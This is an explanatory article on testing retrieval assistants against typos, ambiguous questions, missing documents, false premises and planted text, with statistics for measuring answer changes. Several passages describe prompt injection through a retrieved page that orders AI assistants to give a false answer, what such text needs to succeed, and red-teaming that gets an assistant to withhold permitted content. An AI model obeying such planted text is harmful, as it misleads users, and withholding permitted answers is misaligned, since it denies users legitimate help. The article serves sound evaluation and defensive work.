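# Testing retrieval assistants with ambiguous questions, noisy inputs, missing context and adversarial prompts

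## What is a retrieval assistant, and what can go wrong with its input?

A retrieval assistant is a language model that looks up documents and answers from them. Search engines that write a paragraph above their links work this way, and so do customer-service bots that draw on a company's help pages. Engineers usually call the technique retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a name that Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). Their design combined two sources of information. The first is the model's parametric knowledge, which is whatever it can answer using only the numerical weights, or parameters, it learned in training. The second is a collection of documents. Lewis and colleagues saw an advantage in keeping the documents separate, because people can inspect them, correct them, or replace the whole collection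 when the world changes.

The drawback is that the answer now depends on material the developer only partly controls. People mistype questions, leave out part of what they mean and include false assumptions. The documents may lack the answer, contain mistakes, or come from someone who wants to steer the assistant. To test for such faults, a tester makes a controlled change, called a perturbation, to the question, the documents or the conversation, and checks whether the assistant's behaviour changes as it should.

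The short question "What is the capital of Georgia?" can have nearly all of these faults. It comes from OverSearchQA, a question set by Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*. The set pairs it with "What is the capital of the country of Georgia?", which has one answer, Tbilisi. Without the words "the country of", the answer could also be Atlanta, the capital of the US state.

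### From question to answer

Before anyone asks a question, the developer cuts the documents into passages, or chunks, and stores them in a searchable index. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off in chunk size. Large chunks obscure the central point, while small ones break up the meaning. Suppose an article opens with the name Tbilisi and mentions three sentences later that "it is the capital of Georgia". If the developer cuts the text between the two, one chunk contains the fact but not the city's name.

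The simplest systems search for the user's literal words. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes this as the standard arrangement, in which the system runs one query, retrieves the k best passages and pastes them into a fixed prompt. Many systems rewrite the question first. *Read the Docs Before Rewriting* (2025) treats the process as three functions, which in simplified notation are Q = rewrite(q), D = retrieve(Q) and a = answer(q, D), where q is the user's question, Q the set of rewritten queries, D the retrieved documents and a the answer. The answering model receives the original question along with the documents, so it may still detect that the rewriter changed the meaning.

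*RAGSmith* (2025) covers two common kinds of query rewriting, and either can settle what "Georgia" means before the system retrieves any documents. In one, the system uses the conversation so far to write a query that stands on its own. If the user has just been asking about Atlanta's airport, "capital of the US state of Georgia" is a sensible result. In the other, a language model drafts a short hypothetical answer and the system searches for text that resembles it. If the draft begins "Tbilisi is the capital of Georgia", the model has assumed the user meant the country, and the user sees no sign that the question could also have been about the US state.

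The retriever is the component that selects documents for a query. A sparse retriever ranks passages by the words they share with the query and usually gives rare words more weight. For the Georgia question it will find pages on both places, and perhaps one on venture capital in Atlanta. A dense retriever relies on an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the query's vector u and the passage's vector v:

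cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. A dense retriever can therefore match "seat of government" to "capital", even though they share no words. A sparse retriever is often safer for exact names and product codes, because a dense one may return something merely similar. If the user types "Gorgia", a sparse retriever without spelling correction loses the most informative word in the query. In a dense retriever, the typo shifts the query vector by an amount that is hard to predict.

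The two methods fail on different inputs, so many systems run both and merge the rankings. Mu and colleagues call this hybrid search the mainstream approach. A reranker then often reorders the top results. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) describes the usual type, a cross-encoder, which takes the query and a passage together and scores the pair. This is more precise than comparing separately computed vectors but slower, so the reranker handles only the top results.

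The assistant puts the best passages into the prompt. In the pipeline of *A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the model receives five chunks for each question, with instructions to use only that evidence and put one factual claim in each sentence. A separate module then checks the claims against the chunks. Many public assistants also attach citations so that readers can do the same check by hand. For the Georgia question, if three chunks are about Tbilisi and two are about Atlanta, the evidence shows the ambiguity. If all five are about Tbilisi, the model can recognize another reading only from the question's wording and its own parametric knowledge.

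Telling a model not to use outside knowledge does not remove that knowledge. Almost any current model can name the capital of Georgia without documents, so a correct answer of "Tbilisi" is no evidence that the assistant read the passages. The question is useful as an illustration but would be a poor test of whether answers come from the documents.

### Search agents, and how an early error spreads

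A search agent repeats the retrieval step and decides when to stop. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce such a system to three actions. It can search for a ranked list of titles, addresses and short snippets, fetch the content of one page, or stop and answer. It chooses each action based on the question, its earlier actions and everything those actions returned. A deep research agent has the same three actions but writes a long report from the pages it has gathered, so it also has to reconcile sources that disagree.

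In a single-pass assistant, an early error spreads because each stage works from the previous stage's output. A reranker cannot promote a passage that the retriever missed. An agent could in principle recover by searching again, but its later searches depend on its earlier ones. Suppose someone asks for a briefing on the population, transport and largest employers of Georgia's capital. The first results are about Atlanta, so the agent next searches for "Atlanta population" and "Atlanta largest employers". The pages it finds are consistent with one another, and the finished report is well cited throughout, but it is about the wrong city if the user meant the country.

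In *Explore Before Committing*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe how most agents follow a single line of search, so when several directions are plausible, they must pick one before comparing the evidence. Later retrieval and writing stay within that direction, and further searches can make the agent more confident in it without making it more likely to be right. Zhou and colleagues therefore label each failed run by the earliest stage at which the error became unrecoverable, so that one mistake isn't counted several times.

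Agents also fail for reasons that have little to do with their first choice of direction. Yu and colleagues list agents that rely on snippets without opening the page, overlook evidence they have already retrieved, or stop before they have enough. They distinguish these from mechanical failures such as a malformed command, a dead link or a site that blocks automated visitors. Without that distinction, a tester might mistake a blocked page for poor reasoning. The final answer alone is also rarely enough to identify the cause of a failure, because a bare "Atlanta" could come from the rewriter, the retriever or the answering model, and testers need a record of the intermediate steps to tell which.

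### Six variants of one question

The table shows one fault at a time. The question names the country in every row except the ambiguous one, so that no row has a second fault.

| Fault | Question | Documents that the retriever returns | Desired behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | "What is the captial of the country of Georgia?" | Accurate passages on Tbilisi | Same answer: Tbilisi |
| Ambiguity | "What is the capital of Georgia?" | Accurate passages on the country and the US state | Clarifying question, or both answers with each place named |
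| No useful documents | "What is the capital of the country of Georgia?" | Passages on Georgian wine and mountain roads | Abstention: the documents do not contain the answer |
| False document | "What is the capital of the country of Georgia?" | One passage with Kutaisi as the capital, several with Tbilisi | Resistance: Tbilisi, ideally with a note of the conflict |
| False premise | "When did the country of Georgia move its capital from Tbilisi to Batumi?" | Accurate passages on Tbilisi | Correction: no such move took place |
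| Planted text | "What is the capital of the country of Georgia?" | Accurate passages, plus a page with a line ordering AI assistants to answer "Batumi" | Resistance: Tbilisi, with the order ignored |

The typo is a meaning-preserving perturbation, a change that leaves the right answer the same. Likewise, if the ambiguous question contains a typo, the assistant should still ask its clarifying question. The answer should also stay the same despite the false document and the planted text. When the question is ambiguous, documents are missing or the premise is false, the assistant should respond differently. A score that rewards only stability would therefore be misleading, because an assistant that replied "Tbilisi" in all six cases would look perfectly consistent but fail half of them.

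Several of the desired behaviours depend on whether the assistant must answer only from its documents, which the tester has to decide in advance. Abstention means withholding a direct answer and saying that it is unknown, unsupported or unclear. This is clearly right for the third row if the assistant's instructions confine it to the documents. A general-purpose assistant without that instruction could reasonably answer "Tbilisi" and add that none of its sources confirm it. When several accurate passages accompany the false document, the assistant can resist it by weighing the evidence well. If the false passage about Kutaisi were the only one, an assistant confined to its documents could resist it only by using knowledge it had been told to ignore.

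Under the grading instructions of Xie and colleagues, an assistant passes on the ambiguous question if it asks for clarification or covers more than one reading, and fails if it gives a single answer with no caveat. The better of the two acceptable replies depends on the number of readings. An assistant can give two capitals in one sentence, but it has good reason to ask which person the user means when forty people share a surname. The instructions also count correcting a false premise as abstention, even when the assistant goes on to answer the corrected question. A single abstention figure can therefore combine "I don't know", clarifying questions and confident corrections, which are very different replies for a user to receive.

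Planted text differs from an ordinary false document because somebody wrote it for the assistant to find. According to Mu and colleagues, it must resemble the target query closely enough for the retriever to rank it among the top passages, and once in the prompt it must be persuasive enough to override what the model already knows. An accidental error on a web page must meet the same two conditions, but nobody has tuned it to meet them. The planted text may be a false claim or, as in the table, a command.

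### Robustness testing and red-teaming

A tester can turn such a table into a test in two ways. In robustness testing, the tester defines a set of changes beforehand, applies them all and estimates the assistant's average behaviour over the set. For example, the tester might swap two neighbouring letters in each of a thousand questions and report how often the answer stays the same. In red-teaming, the tester searches for inputs that cause failure, usually adapting each attempt to the result of the last.

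The word "robustness" covers both ideas in the literature, which causes confusion. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) separates them formally. It defines adversarial robustness by the worst case,

AdvRobustness(f) = 1 − sup Risk(a, f),

where f is the model and the supremum (the least upper bound, in effect the maximum) runs over every attack a in a permitted family. Stability is a separate quantity, which describes how little the model's outputs shift under small changes to the input. Suppose ten different typos in the Georgia question leave nine answers intact and turn one into "Atlanta". The average over the ten is 90 per cent. The worst case is a failure, and an adversary needs only that one. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) draws the corresponding line between kinds of edit: typing slips and scanning errors occur without regard to the model,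 whereas adversarial edits are small changes that an attacker selects for their effect on it.

Official definitions follow roughly the same division. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes "model testing" with a pre-defined set of prompts from red-teaming, in which human testers use adversarial prompts or stress tests to break an application's rules. Its testers could succeed by extracting forbidden content or by getting the application to withhold permitted content. In the Georgia case, a red-teamer who talks an assistant out of naming Tbilisi has found a real fault, just as if the assistant had answered "Batumi". One of the eight lessons in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's red team, is that red-teaming is not safety benchmarking.

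The two methods support different conclusions, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how different. Suppose a system passes a fixed test of 520 prompts with no failures, and its true failure rate could be either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. The clean result is (0.999 / 0.9995)^520, or about 0.77, times as likely under the higher rate, so it lowers the odds on that rate by less than a quarter. The test is more informative about common failures, since 458 clean prompts cut the odds on a 1 per cent rate, as against 0.5 per cent, by a factor of ten. Both figures assume that the prompts are roughly independent trials. A single failure that a red-teamer can reproduce shows that the system can fail in that way, whereas a clean run of any feasible length gives almost no evidence on that question when the failure is rare.

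Testers increasingly report red-teaming results as a number too, usually the attack success rate, which is the share of adversarial attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wants. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that such a rate estimates something definite only if the tester specifies what counts as success, which attack goals the sample represents and under what conditions the attacker works. The rule for combining attempts matters just as much. If each attempt to make the assistant answer "Batumi" works 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, an attacker allowed fifty attempts will succeed at least once 92 per cent of the time. Testers could report either figure as the assistant's attack success rate.

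## How is a perturbation test built, and how is a change in behaviour measured?

A perturbation test compares an assistant's reply to an original input with its reply to a changed version of that input, so before running the test, the tester decides how the second reply should relate to the first.

### Invariance tests and directional tests

The idea behind perturbation tests comes from software engineering, where it is called metamorphic testing. Programmers often don't know the correct output for a complicated input, but they can say how the output should change when the input changes. For example, a search restricted to one year should never return more results than the same search without the restriction.

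Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, brought this idea to language models with CheckList, a method and software tool that has three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple cases with known answers. In an invariance test, the tester makes a change, such as adding a typo, that should not affect the output. In a directional expectation test, the change should move the output in a known direction. For example, if software rates the sentiment of tweets to airlines, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its rating more positive.

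Ribeiro and colleagues ran such tests on commercial sentiment classifiers. Swapping two neighbouring characters changed the predicted sentiment of 5.6 per cent of tweets for Microsoft's product, 10.2 per cent for Google's and 10.4 per cent for Amazon's. Adding a negative phrase made Google's rating noticeably more positive in 34.6 per cent of cases. These products date from 2019 and 2020, so the rates are weak evidence about current models, but testers still use the design. In a user study, practitioners who had CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

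In the Georgia table, the typo, the false document and the planted text call for invariance tests, while the other three rows call for directional ones. Neither type requires the tester to know the right answer, so both work on unlabelled questions. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) points out that such a test checks only the relation between two outputs, not whether either is correct. An assistant that wrongly answers "Kutaisi" both with and without the typo would pass. Testers of retrieval assistants therefore usually start from questions with known answers and also label whether each output is correct.

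### Choosing questions and changing them

The seed questions should resemble those the assistant will receive in use. Results can differ a lot by subject, which is one reason Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, used three sets: queries people had typed into Google (Natural Questions), questions that need more than one document (HotpotQA), and biomedical questions (BioASQ). Keeping only the seeds that the assistant answers correctly at first, because only those can go from right to wrong, produces an apparent drop in accuracy even if the perturbation does nothing. Some of those first answers were lucky, and a few will be wrong on any second run.

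The tester then chooses the kind and strength of the change. Perçin and colleagues simulated typos by replacing letters with their neighbours on a keyboard, in either 10 or 25 per cent of a question's words, and made five perturbed versions of each seed. The nominal strength can be misleading on short questions. Their example, "when does the cannes film festival take place", has eight words, and the versions they print for the two strengths each contain one misspelled word. Recording how many words actually changed is safer.

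To change a question's style, testers usually have a language model rewrite it, and they must then check that the rewrite changed only what they intended. Perçin and colleagues checked their rewrites automatically by measuring the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and new questions, and by measuring perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a low probability to a text. Typos raised perplexity, but GPT-4o's rewrites had lower perplexity than the originals, so unnatural wording could not explain the damage those rewrites did.

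Neither number establishes that the question kept its meaning. One classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues tested, a fine-tuned BERT model, failed to distinguish the two questions in 98 per cent of pairs such as "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" and "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?" That model is old, but changing one small word can still reverse a question's meaning while barely changing its embedding.

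People therefore need to read a sample. For *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026) had two co-authors check 100 model-generated rewrites, and they passed 96 and 98 per cent. With a sample of 100, a pass rate of 96 per cent is compatible with a true rate from about 90 to 98 per cent. Up to about a tenth of the rewrites could therefore be faulty, which matters if the effect under study is of similar size.

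Rewrites by people can also change a question's meaning. Jang and colleagues include one that changed "Which film has the director born earlier", followed by two titles, to "Who was born first director of", followed by the same titles. The rewrite asks for a person instead of a film. If the scorer still looks for the film's title, an assistant that correctly names the director gets no credit.

A more basic problem arises when the tester deliberately changes a question's meaning but keeps the old answer key. Perçin and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make some questions "unclear to answer" and then checked whether the original answer appeared in the reply. If the rewritten question really is ambiguous, the assistant may be right to ask what the user means, but that reply would be scored as a failure. Such a change needs a directional test that also accepts a clarifying question.

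### Running the pairs, and rerunning the originals

The tester should send each original and perturbed question in a fresh conversation to the same model version, with the same instructions, document index, number of retrieved passages and temperature (a setting for how randomly the model picks each word). If the assistant searches the live web, the tester should alternate original and perturbed questions rather than run them in separate batches. Otherwise, a web page that changes between batches could look like an effect of the perturbation.

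Two runs of an identical question can give different answers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that coding agents' scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of more than 1.5 percentage points, even at temperature 0, where the model should in principle always pick the most likely word. The guide warns that improvements of 2 to 3 points, which are common in published comparisons, fit within that variation. Search agents also take many steps in changing environments, so there is no reason to assume their results vary less.

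Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this source of error from the other main one. If A(x, ε) is the score on question x in a run with random seed ε, then

Var[A] = Var_x(E_ε[A]) + E_x(Var_ε[A]).

The first term is data noise, which comes from which questions the tester happened to draw. The second is prediction noise, which comes from the model answering the same question differently from run to run. Averaging over repeated runs reduces prediction noise, but only adding more questions reduces the effect of data noise.

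Comparing the two conditions question by question also helps, because a hard question tends to be hard in both. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If the tester treats the results of two models as unrelated samples, and each model solves about half the problems, their scores must differ by 11 percentage points to reach the usual 5 per cent significance level. Pairing the results by problem reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over runs reduces it to between 2 and 4. Wang compares models, but the same arithmetic applies to comparing original and perturbed questions.

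Repeated runs can also show how many answers change when nothing has been altered. Jang and colleagues ran their evaluation three times and found that accuracy varied little compared with the drop after human rewrites, which is good evidence that the drop is real. But stable accuracy doesn't show how many answers changed, because two runs can have the same accuracy and still disagree on many questions if as many answers improve as get worse.

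Jang and colleagues also varied the temperature. Their assistants decide for each question whether to search. On one question set, that decision flipped after rewording in 43 to 45 per cent of cases at every temperature from 0 to 1, which suggests that randomness in how the assistant picks its words is not the main cause. The flip rate between two runs of the same original question is a more direct baseline, because it also captures variation that temperature does not control.

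### Holding the documents fixed

If a typo leads to a wrong answer, either the retriever found worse documents or the generator, the model that writes the answer, misinterpreted the question. The tester can distinguish these causes by controlling which version of the question each component receives. Let q be the original question and q′ the perturbed one, and let D and D′ be the documents the retriever returns for q and q′, respectively.

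| Generator receives | Meaning of a change from the baseline |
|---|---|
| q with D | (baseline) |
| q′ with D | The generator is sensitive to the new wording |
| q with D′ | The new documents are less useful |
| q′ with D′ | Combined effect, as a user would experience it |

The two separate effects may not add up to the combined effect. A generator may interpret the typo "Gorgia" correctly when the passages are all about Tbilisi, but fail when the typo has also caused the retriever to return passages about something else.

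Perçin and colleagues used a related design, testing four retriever set-ups alone, then three generators alone, then all twelve combinations. They tested the generators once without any documents ("closed-book") and once with only the correct documents ("oracle"). The generators were Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, all small models from before 2025.

Typos made the generators perform much worse in the closed-book condition, but performance mostly recovered when the prompt contained the correct documents (the oracle condition), especially at the 10 per cent strength. At that strength, the strongest retriever on Natural Questions found only 50 per cent of the relevant passages in its top five results, compared with 65 per cent for clean questions. For these systems, then, most of the harm from typos occurred in retrieval. A closed-book test would have suggested that the generator was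 the main problem, which is why Perçin and colleagues recommend the oracle condition. That condition is optimistic, however, because it removes the irrelevant passages that a real retriever would return. Reusing D, which includes irrelevant passages, is closer to normal use.

They also correlated, across questions, the change in each component with the change in the whole system. On the biomedical set, with the BGE retriever and the Llama generator, the system's losses under typos correlated more strongly with the retriever's losses (0.21 and 0.23 at the two strengths) than with the oracle generator's (0.04 and 0.12). With redundant wording, the correlation was higher for the generator (0.35) than for the retriever (0.05). The pattern can help in deciding what to fix first, but all the correlations are weak. The highest for this pairing on either of the two sets they compare is 0.40, which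 corresponds to 16 per cent of the variance.

A search agent is harder to analyse in parts, because changing the question changes the searches and there is no single D to hold fixed. The tester can freeze the collection that the agent searches, log every query and find the first step where the two runs diverge.

### Four measures of change

A test has n questions, and each reply has a label such as "correct" or "wrong". The label of the reply to original question i is y_i, and the label after the perturbation is y′_i. The indicator 1[...] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

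Accuracy drop = (1/n) Σ 1[y_i = correct] − (1/n) Σ 1[y′_i = correct]

Flip rate = (1/n) Σ 1[y_i ≠ y′_i]

Suppose each of n questions is marked either right or wrong before and after the perturbation. If b questions go from right to wrong and c go from wrong to right, the accuracy drop is (b − c)/n and the flip rate is (b + c)/n. The flip rate is always at least as large as the drop because it adds c instead of subtracting it.

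The other two measures need no labels. Jang and colleagues convert each answer into an embedding vector e and compare the vectors by cosine. For a perturbation of type v,

Similarity_v = (1/n) Σ cos(e_i,v , e_i,orig).

Diversity describes the spread among all K answers to versions of one question, including the original:

Diversity_i = 2 / (K(K − 1)) × Σ_{v<w} (1 − cos(e_i,v , e_i,w)).

The sum runs over every pair of versions, and the tester then averages the result over questions. Suppose a question has six variants, so K is 7 and there are 21 pairs. Six of the seven answers are identical, and the seventh has a cosine of 0.4 with each of them. Diversity is 6 × 0.6 / 21, or about 0.17, regardless of which version produced the differing answer. Average similarity to the original is 0.9 if a variant produced it, but only 0.4 if the original did. A low similarity score may therefore mean that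 the original answer was the unusual one.

Embedding measures suit long answers, for which "same" and "different" are too crude. They work less well for short facts, because "The capital is Tbilisi" and "The capital is Atlanta" share most of their words and may get similar vectors. Two correct answers of different lengths can also score as dissimilar. Like flip rates, embedding scores must be compared with those from reruns of the original input.

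Some testers ask a model judge, a language model that labels replies, whether two answers mean the same thing. In an example from LatticeFlow's *Text Robustness*, a vendor's description of its own commercial test, a user asks about the "boyling poit of watter" and the assistant asks for the question to be rephrased. The reply scores 0, the same as a wrong temperature would. That may be fair here, since the typos are easy to read through, but a request for clarification would also score 0 if the question were unclear, because the scoring rule compares each reply only with the original answer. For the same reason, an assistant that repeats an error from its original answer gets full marks.

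### A worked example

Take an invented test with 200 questions, each asked once in its original form and once with typos.

| | Right with typos | Wrong with typos | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right originally | 120 | 20 | 140 |
| Wrong originally | 8 | 52 | 60 |
| Total | 128 | 72 | 200 |

Accuracy falls from 70 to 64 per cent, a net loss of 12 correct answers. The outcome changed on 28 questions, a flip rate of 14 per cent, which the two accuracies alone would not show.

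The McNemar test asks whether the drop could be chance. It ignores the 172 questions with the same outcome both times, because they carry no information about direction. If typos made no difference to accuracy, each of the 28 flips would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact two-sided p-value is twice the probability of 8 or fewer heads in 28 tosses:

p = 2 × Σ_{k=0}^{8} C(28, k) / 2²⁸ ≈ 0.036.

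A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in 28. If the tester had ignored the pairing and compared 140 out of 200 with 128 out of 200 as separate samples, the p-value would have been about 0.20, and the drop would have looked like chance variation.

The test considers only the direction of the flips. If 14 went each way, it would find no effect, even though 14 per cent of answers had changed. To judge the flip rate itself, the tester reruns the original questions. If 9 of the 200 outcomes (4.5 per cent) differ between the two unaltered runs, the typos account for roughly 9.5 of the 14 percentage points, and the rest is about the amount of change expected without typos.

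A paired bootstrap gives an interval for any of these figures. The tester draws 200 questions at random from the 200, with replacement, so some repeat and others are left out. Each question's original and perturbed replies stay together. The tester recomputes the drop, repeats the procedure thousands of times and takes the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results. Here that range is about 1 to 11 points, so the drop is probably real but its size is very uncertain. For the excess of 9.5 points, the tester also keeps each question's rerun reply with the other two. If each question has five perturbed versions, all five must stay together because they are not independent.

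The tester can work out beforehand how large a drop the test is able to detect. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) gives the smallest difference that a paired comparison will detect 80 per cent of the time as

z × s_d / √n,

where s_d is the standard deviation of the paired differences and z is 2.80 for a single test at the 5 per cent level. In the invented example s_d is about 0.37, which gives 7.3 points. A true drop of 6 points would thus go unnoticed more than a fifth of the time. To detect a drop of 2 points with a similar flip rate, the tester would need about 2,700 questions.

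Most studies try many perturbations on several assistants, so some comparisons will look significant by chance. With six independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26 per cent. The Holm correction reduces this risk by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest and applying a stricter threshold to the smaller ones. The smallest of m values must be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and the tester stops at the first failure. If the typo test were one of six and had the smallest p-value, its 0.036 would not pass, because the threshold would be 0.0083.

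The correction also makes small effects harder to find. *Science Prediction Universe* compares 78 pairs of AI configurations, which raises z to 4.26 at the strictest level. Its smallest detectable differences range from 0.115 to 0.266 in score. With the same z, the threshold in the invented example is 11 points. Naming two or three perturbations of main interest in advance is usually better than testing thirty and correcting for all of them.

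### Four labels instead of two

The table above counts every reply that lacks the right answer as wrong. Suppose that, of the 20 lost answers, 10 are false statements, 6 are clarifying questions and 4 are abstentions. The typos then removed 20 right answers but introduced only 10 false ones, and for a medical assistant a missing answer is a very different outcome from a false one.

The "wrong both times" cell can also hide changes. If 10 of those 52 replies were abstentions at first and became false statements after the typos, accuracy would stay the same. With four labels (correct, wrong, abstaining and clarifying), the flip rate would be 38 out of 200, or 19 per cent. The tester can then print a four-by-four table showing how many replies moved from each label to another after the typos.

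*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) scores abstention in similar detail. For answerable questions, it reports the share answered correctly, the share that wrongly got "I don't know", and accuracy among the questions the model answered. For unanswerable questions, it reports how often the model abstains and how often it also correctly identifies the missing information. One example asks for x² + y without defining y. A model that answers "I don't know" but cites a problem with x has abstained for the wrong reason, yet a simple abstention rate would count its response as correct.

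These categories leave out ambiguous questions, so testers of retrieval assistants need a separate label for replies that ask the user what they meant. Coverage (how often a system answers) and risk (how often those answers are wrong) depend on the same labels.

String matching cannot assign these four labels, so testers who want them need people or a model judge. Perçin and colleagues counted an answer as right if it contained the expected text, a rule that takes little compute and gives the same result every time. Under this rule, "Do you mean Tbilisi or Atlanta?" counts as a correct answer to the Georgia question, while "I don't know" and "Batumi" are equally wrong.

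### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A model judge makes two kinds of error. Suppose its task is to flag abstentions. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the share of real abstentions that it flags, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of other replies that it correctly leaves alone. If the true abstention rate is θ, the judge will on average report

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for θ and obtains the Rogan–Gladen estimator, originally a correction for medical screening tests:

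θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and the observed abstention rate is 20 per cent, the corrected rate is 0.15/0.85, or about 17.6 per cent. In 1,000 replies, about 176 would be real abstentions, and the judge would flag 159 of them. It would also wrongly flag 41 of the other 824, giving the observed total of 200.

The tester must estimate q₁ and q₀ from a calibration set, a sample of replies labelled by both people and the judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in these estimates. With 1,000 judged replies and a calibration set of 100 abstentions and 100 other replies, their variance formula, without its small-sample adjustment, would give a range of about 12 to 23 per cent for the true rate. The correction of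 2.4 points is much smaller than the width of this range, most of which comes from the calibration set.

Lee and colleagues compared seven recent judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, with human votes on which of two chatbot replies was better. They asked whether a fixed number of human labels is better used to calibrate a judge or to measure the result directly. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the judge is worth using only when both exceed about 85 per cent, even with unlimited replies to judge. None of the seven reached the required quality on this task, though the stronger ones came close. The older GPT-4.1-mini did reach it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, so a model's quality as a judge can depend on the task.

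Deciding whether two texts make the same point seems to be easier than predicting which reply people will like. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of reviewers' comments on scientific papers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968. Only 70 of those pairs were truly similar, so the sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.77 to 0.93. The study then applied the correction for the judge's errors to 65,704 pairs, assuming that its error rates stay the same throughout.

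That assumption is the weak point when a tester compares two conditions. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the true rate differs between the calibration set and the test, provided the judge's errors depend only on the true label. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which the errors also depended on which model was being judged. Two judges graded biology answers by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judges' raw verdicts put it about 12 points behind, because both judges were much less reliable on Gemma's answers. Correcting both models with a single set of error rates made the estimates worse, putting Gemma 22 and 33 points behind.

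Fiedler compared models, but perturbations can cause the same problem. Suppose typos leave the true abstention rate at 17.6 per cent, but many replies now begin with a remark about the spelling. If the judge mistakes enough of these replies for abstentions that its specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.90, the observed rate rises from 20 to 24 per cent, although the assistant abstains no more often. The tester should therefore have people label a random sample of replies from each condition and estimate the judge's error rates separately for each. In Fiedler's biology case, even the best method with separate calibration got the direction right but overstated Gemma's lead nearly threefold, so a poor judge remains a problem after correction.

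Flip rates are especially sensitive to judge error. Suppose an assistant answers 70 per cent of questions correctly and never flips, and the judge of correctness has the same rates of 0.90 and 0.95. If the judge's mistakes on the two replies to a question were independent, it would report flips on 15 per cent of questions, more than the 14 per cent in the worked example. In practice a judge will often make the same mistake on two similar replies, so there should be fewer false flips. Sending the rerun originals to the same judge shows how many false flips remain.

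## What do typos and rewordings do to the answer?

Typos and paraphrases should leave an assistant's answer unchanged. In published tests, their effect ranges from almost nothing to losing about half the correct answers. Most of the damage seems to occur in retrieval, and it is worst when a short question depends on one name and the typo is in that name.

### How a misspelling reaches the answer

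A sparse retriever scores a passage by adding up the weights of the words it shares with the query. In BM25, the usual formula, a word's weight is roughly log(N/n), where N is the number of passages in the index and n is the number that contain the word. Suppose the query is "Who wrote Dolores Claiborne?" and, in an index of a million passages, 50,000 contain "wrote" and 10 contain "Claiborne". The weights are then about 3.0 and 11.5. A misspelled word no longer matches, so typing "worte" lowers the right passage's score only slightly, but typing "Clairborne" lowers it much more because the query loses its most useful word.

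A dense retriever doesn't need an exact match. Its embedding model splits an unfamiliar string into shorter fragments from its vocabulary, which shifts the query vector. Whether this changes the ranking depends on how close the competing passages' scores are. Suppose the right passage has a cosine similarity of 0.62 with the clean question and its nearest rival has 0.60. A typo that changes these to 0.57 and 0.59 reverses their order, although both shifts are small.

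Some assistants also decide for each question whether to search. They may search only when the model seems unsure of its answer, and a misspelling can make it seem more or less sure. The assistant may then search unnecessarily, which adds delay and expense, or skip a search it needs and rely only on what the model learned in training.

### Assistants that decide when to search

Jang and colleagues tested such assistants, called adaptive assistants, on six question sets. A single document can answer the questions in Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD, while those in HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue need facts from several. A language model or a software tool produced six variants of each of 500 questions per set: casual wording, hard-to-read wording, a statement, a command, spelling errors and grammatical errors. Twelve volunteers also supplied two rewrites for each of 100 questions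 per set.

The study compared two methods of deciding when to search. DRAGIN monitors word probabilities and attention weights as the model writes, and searches when they indicate uncertainty. Search-o1 lets the model write its own search queries while it reasons. The study ran both methods with Llama-3.1-8B and with QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, and used BM25 for retrieval.

Spelling errors lowered accuracy more than any other machine-made variant. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, QwQ-32B with Search-o1 fell from 63.4 to 50.6 per cent correct. Averaged over three runs, the drop was nearly the same, from 62.2 to 49.0. Turning the question into a statement or a command left accuracy at 63 to 64 per cent, and casual wording lowered it by about three points. On the same dataset, spelling errors cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B with DRAGIN almost in half, from 41.0 to 21.2 per cent.

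The errors were heavy. One misspelled question, with five of its twelve words altered, reads "Who is ght childer ar the directer of filme Mukhyamantri (1996 Film )?" A person can still understand it, but few people make that many errors when typing.

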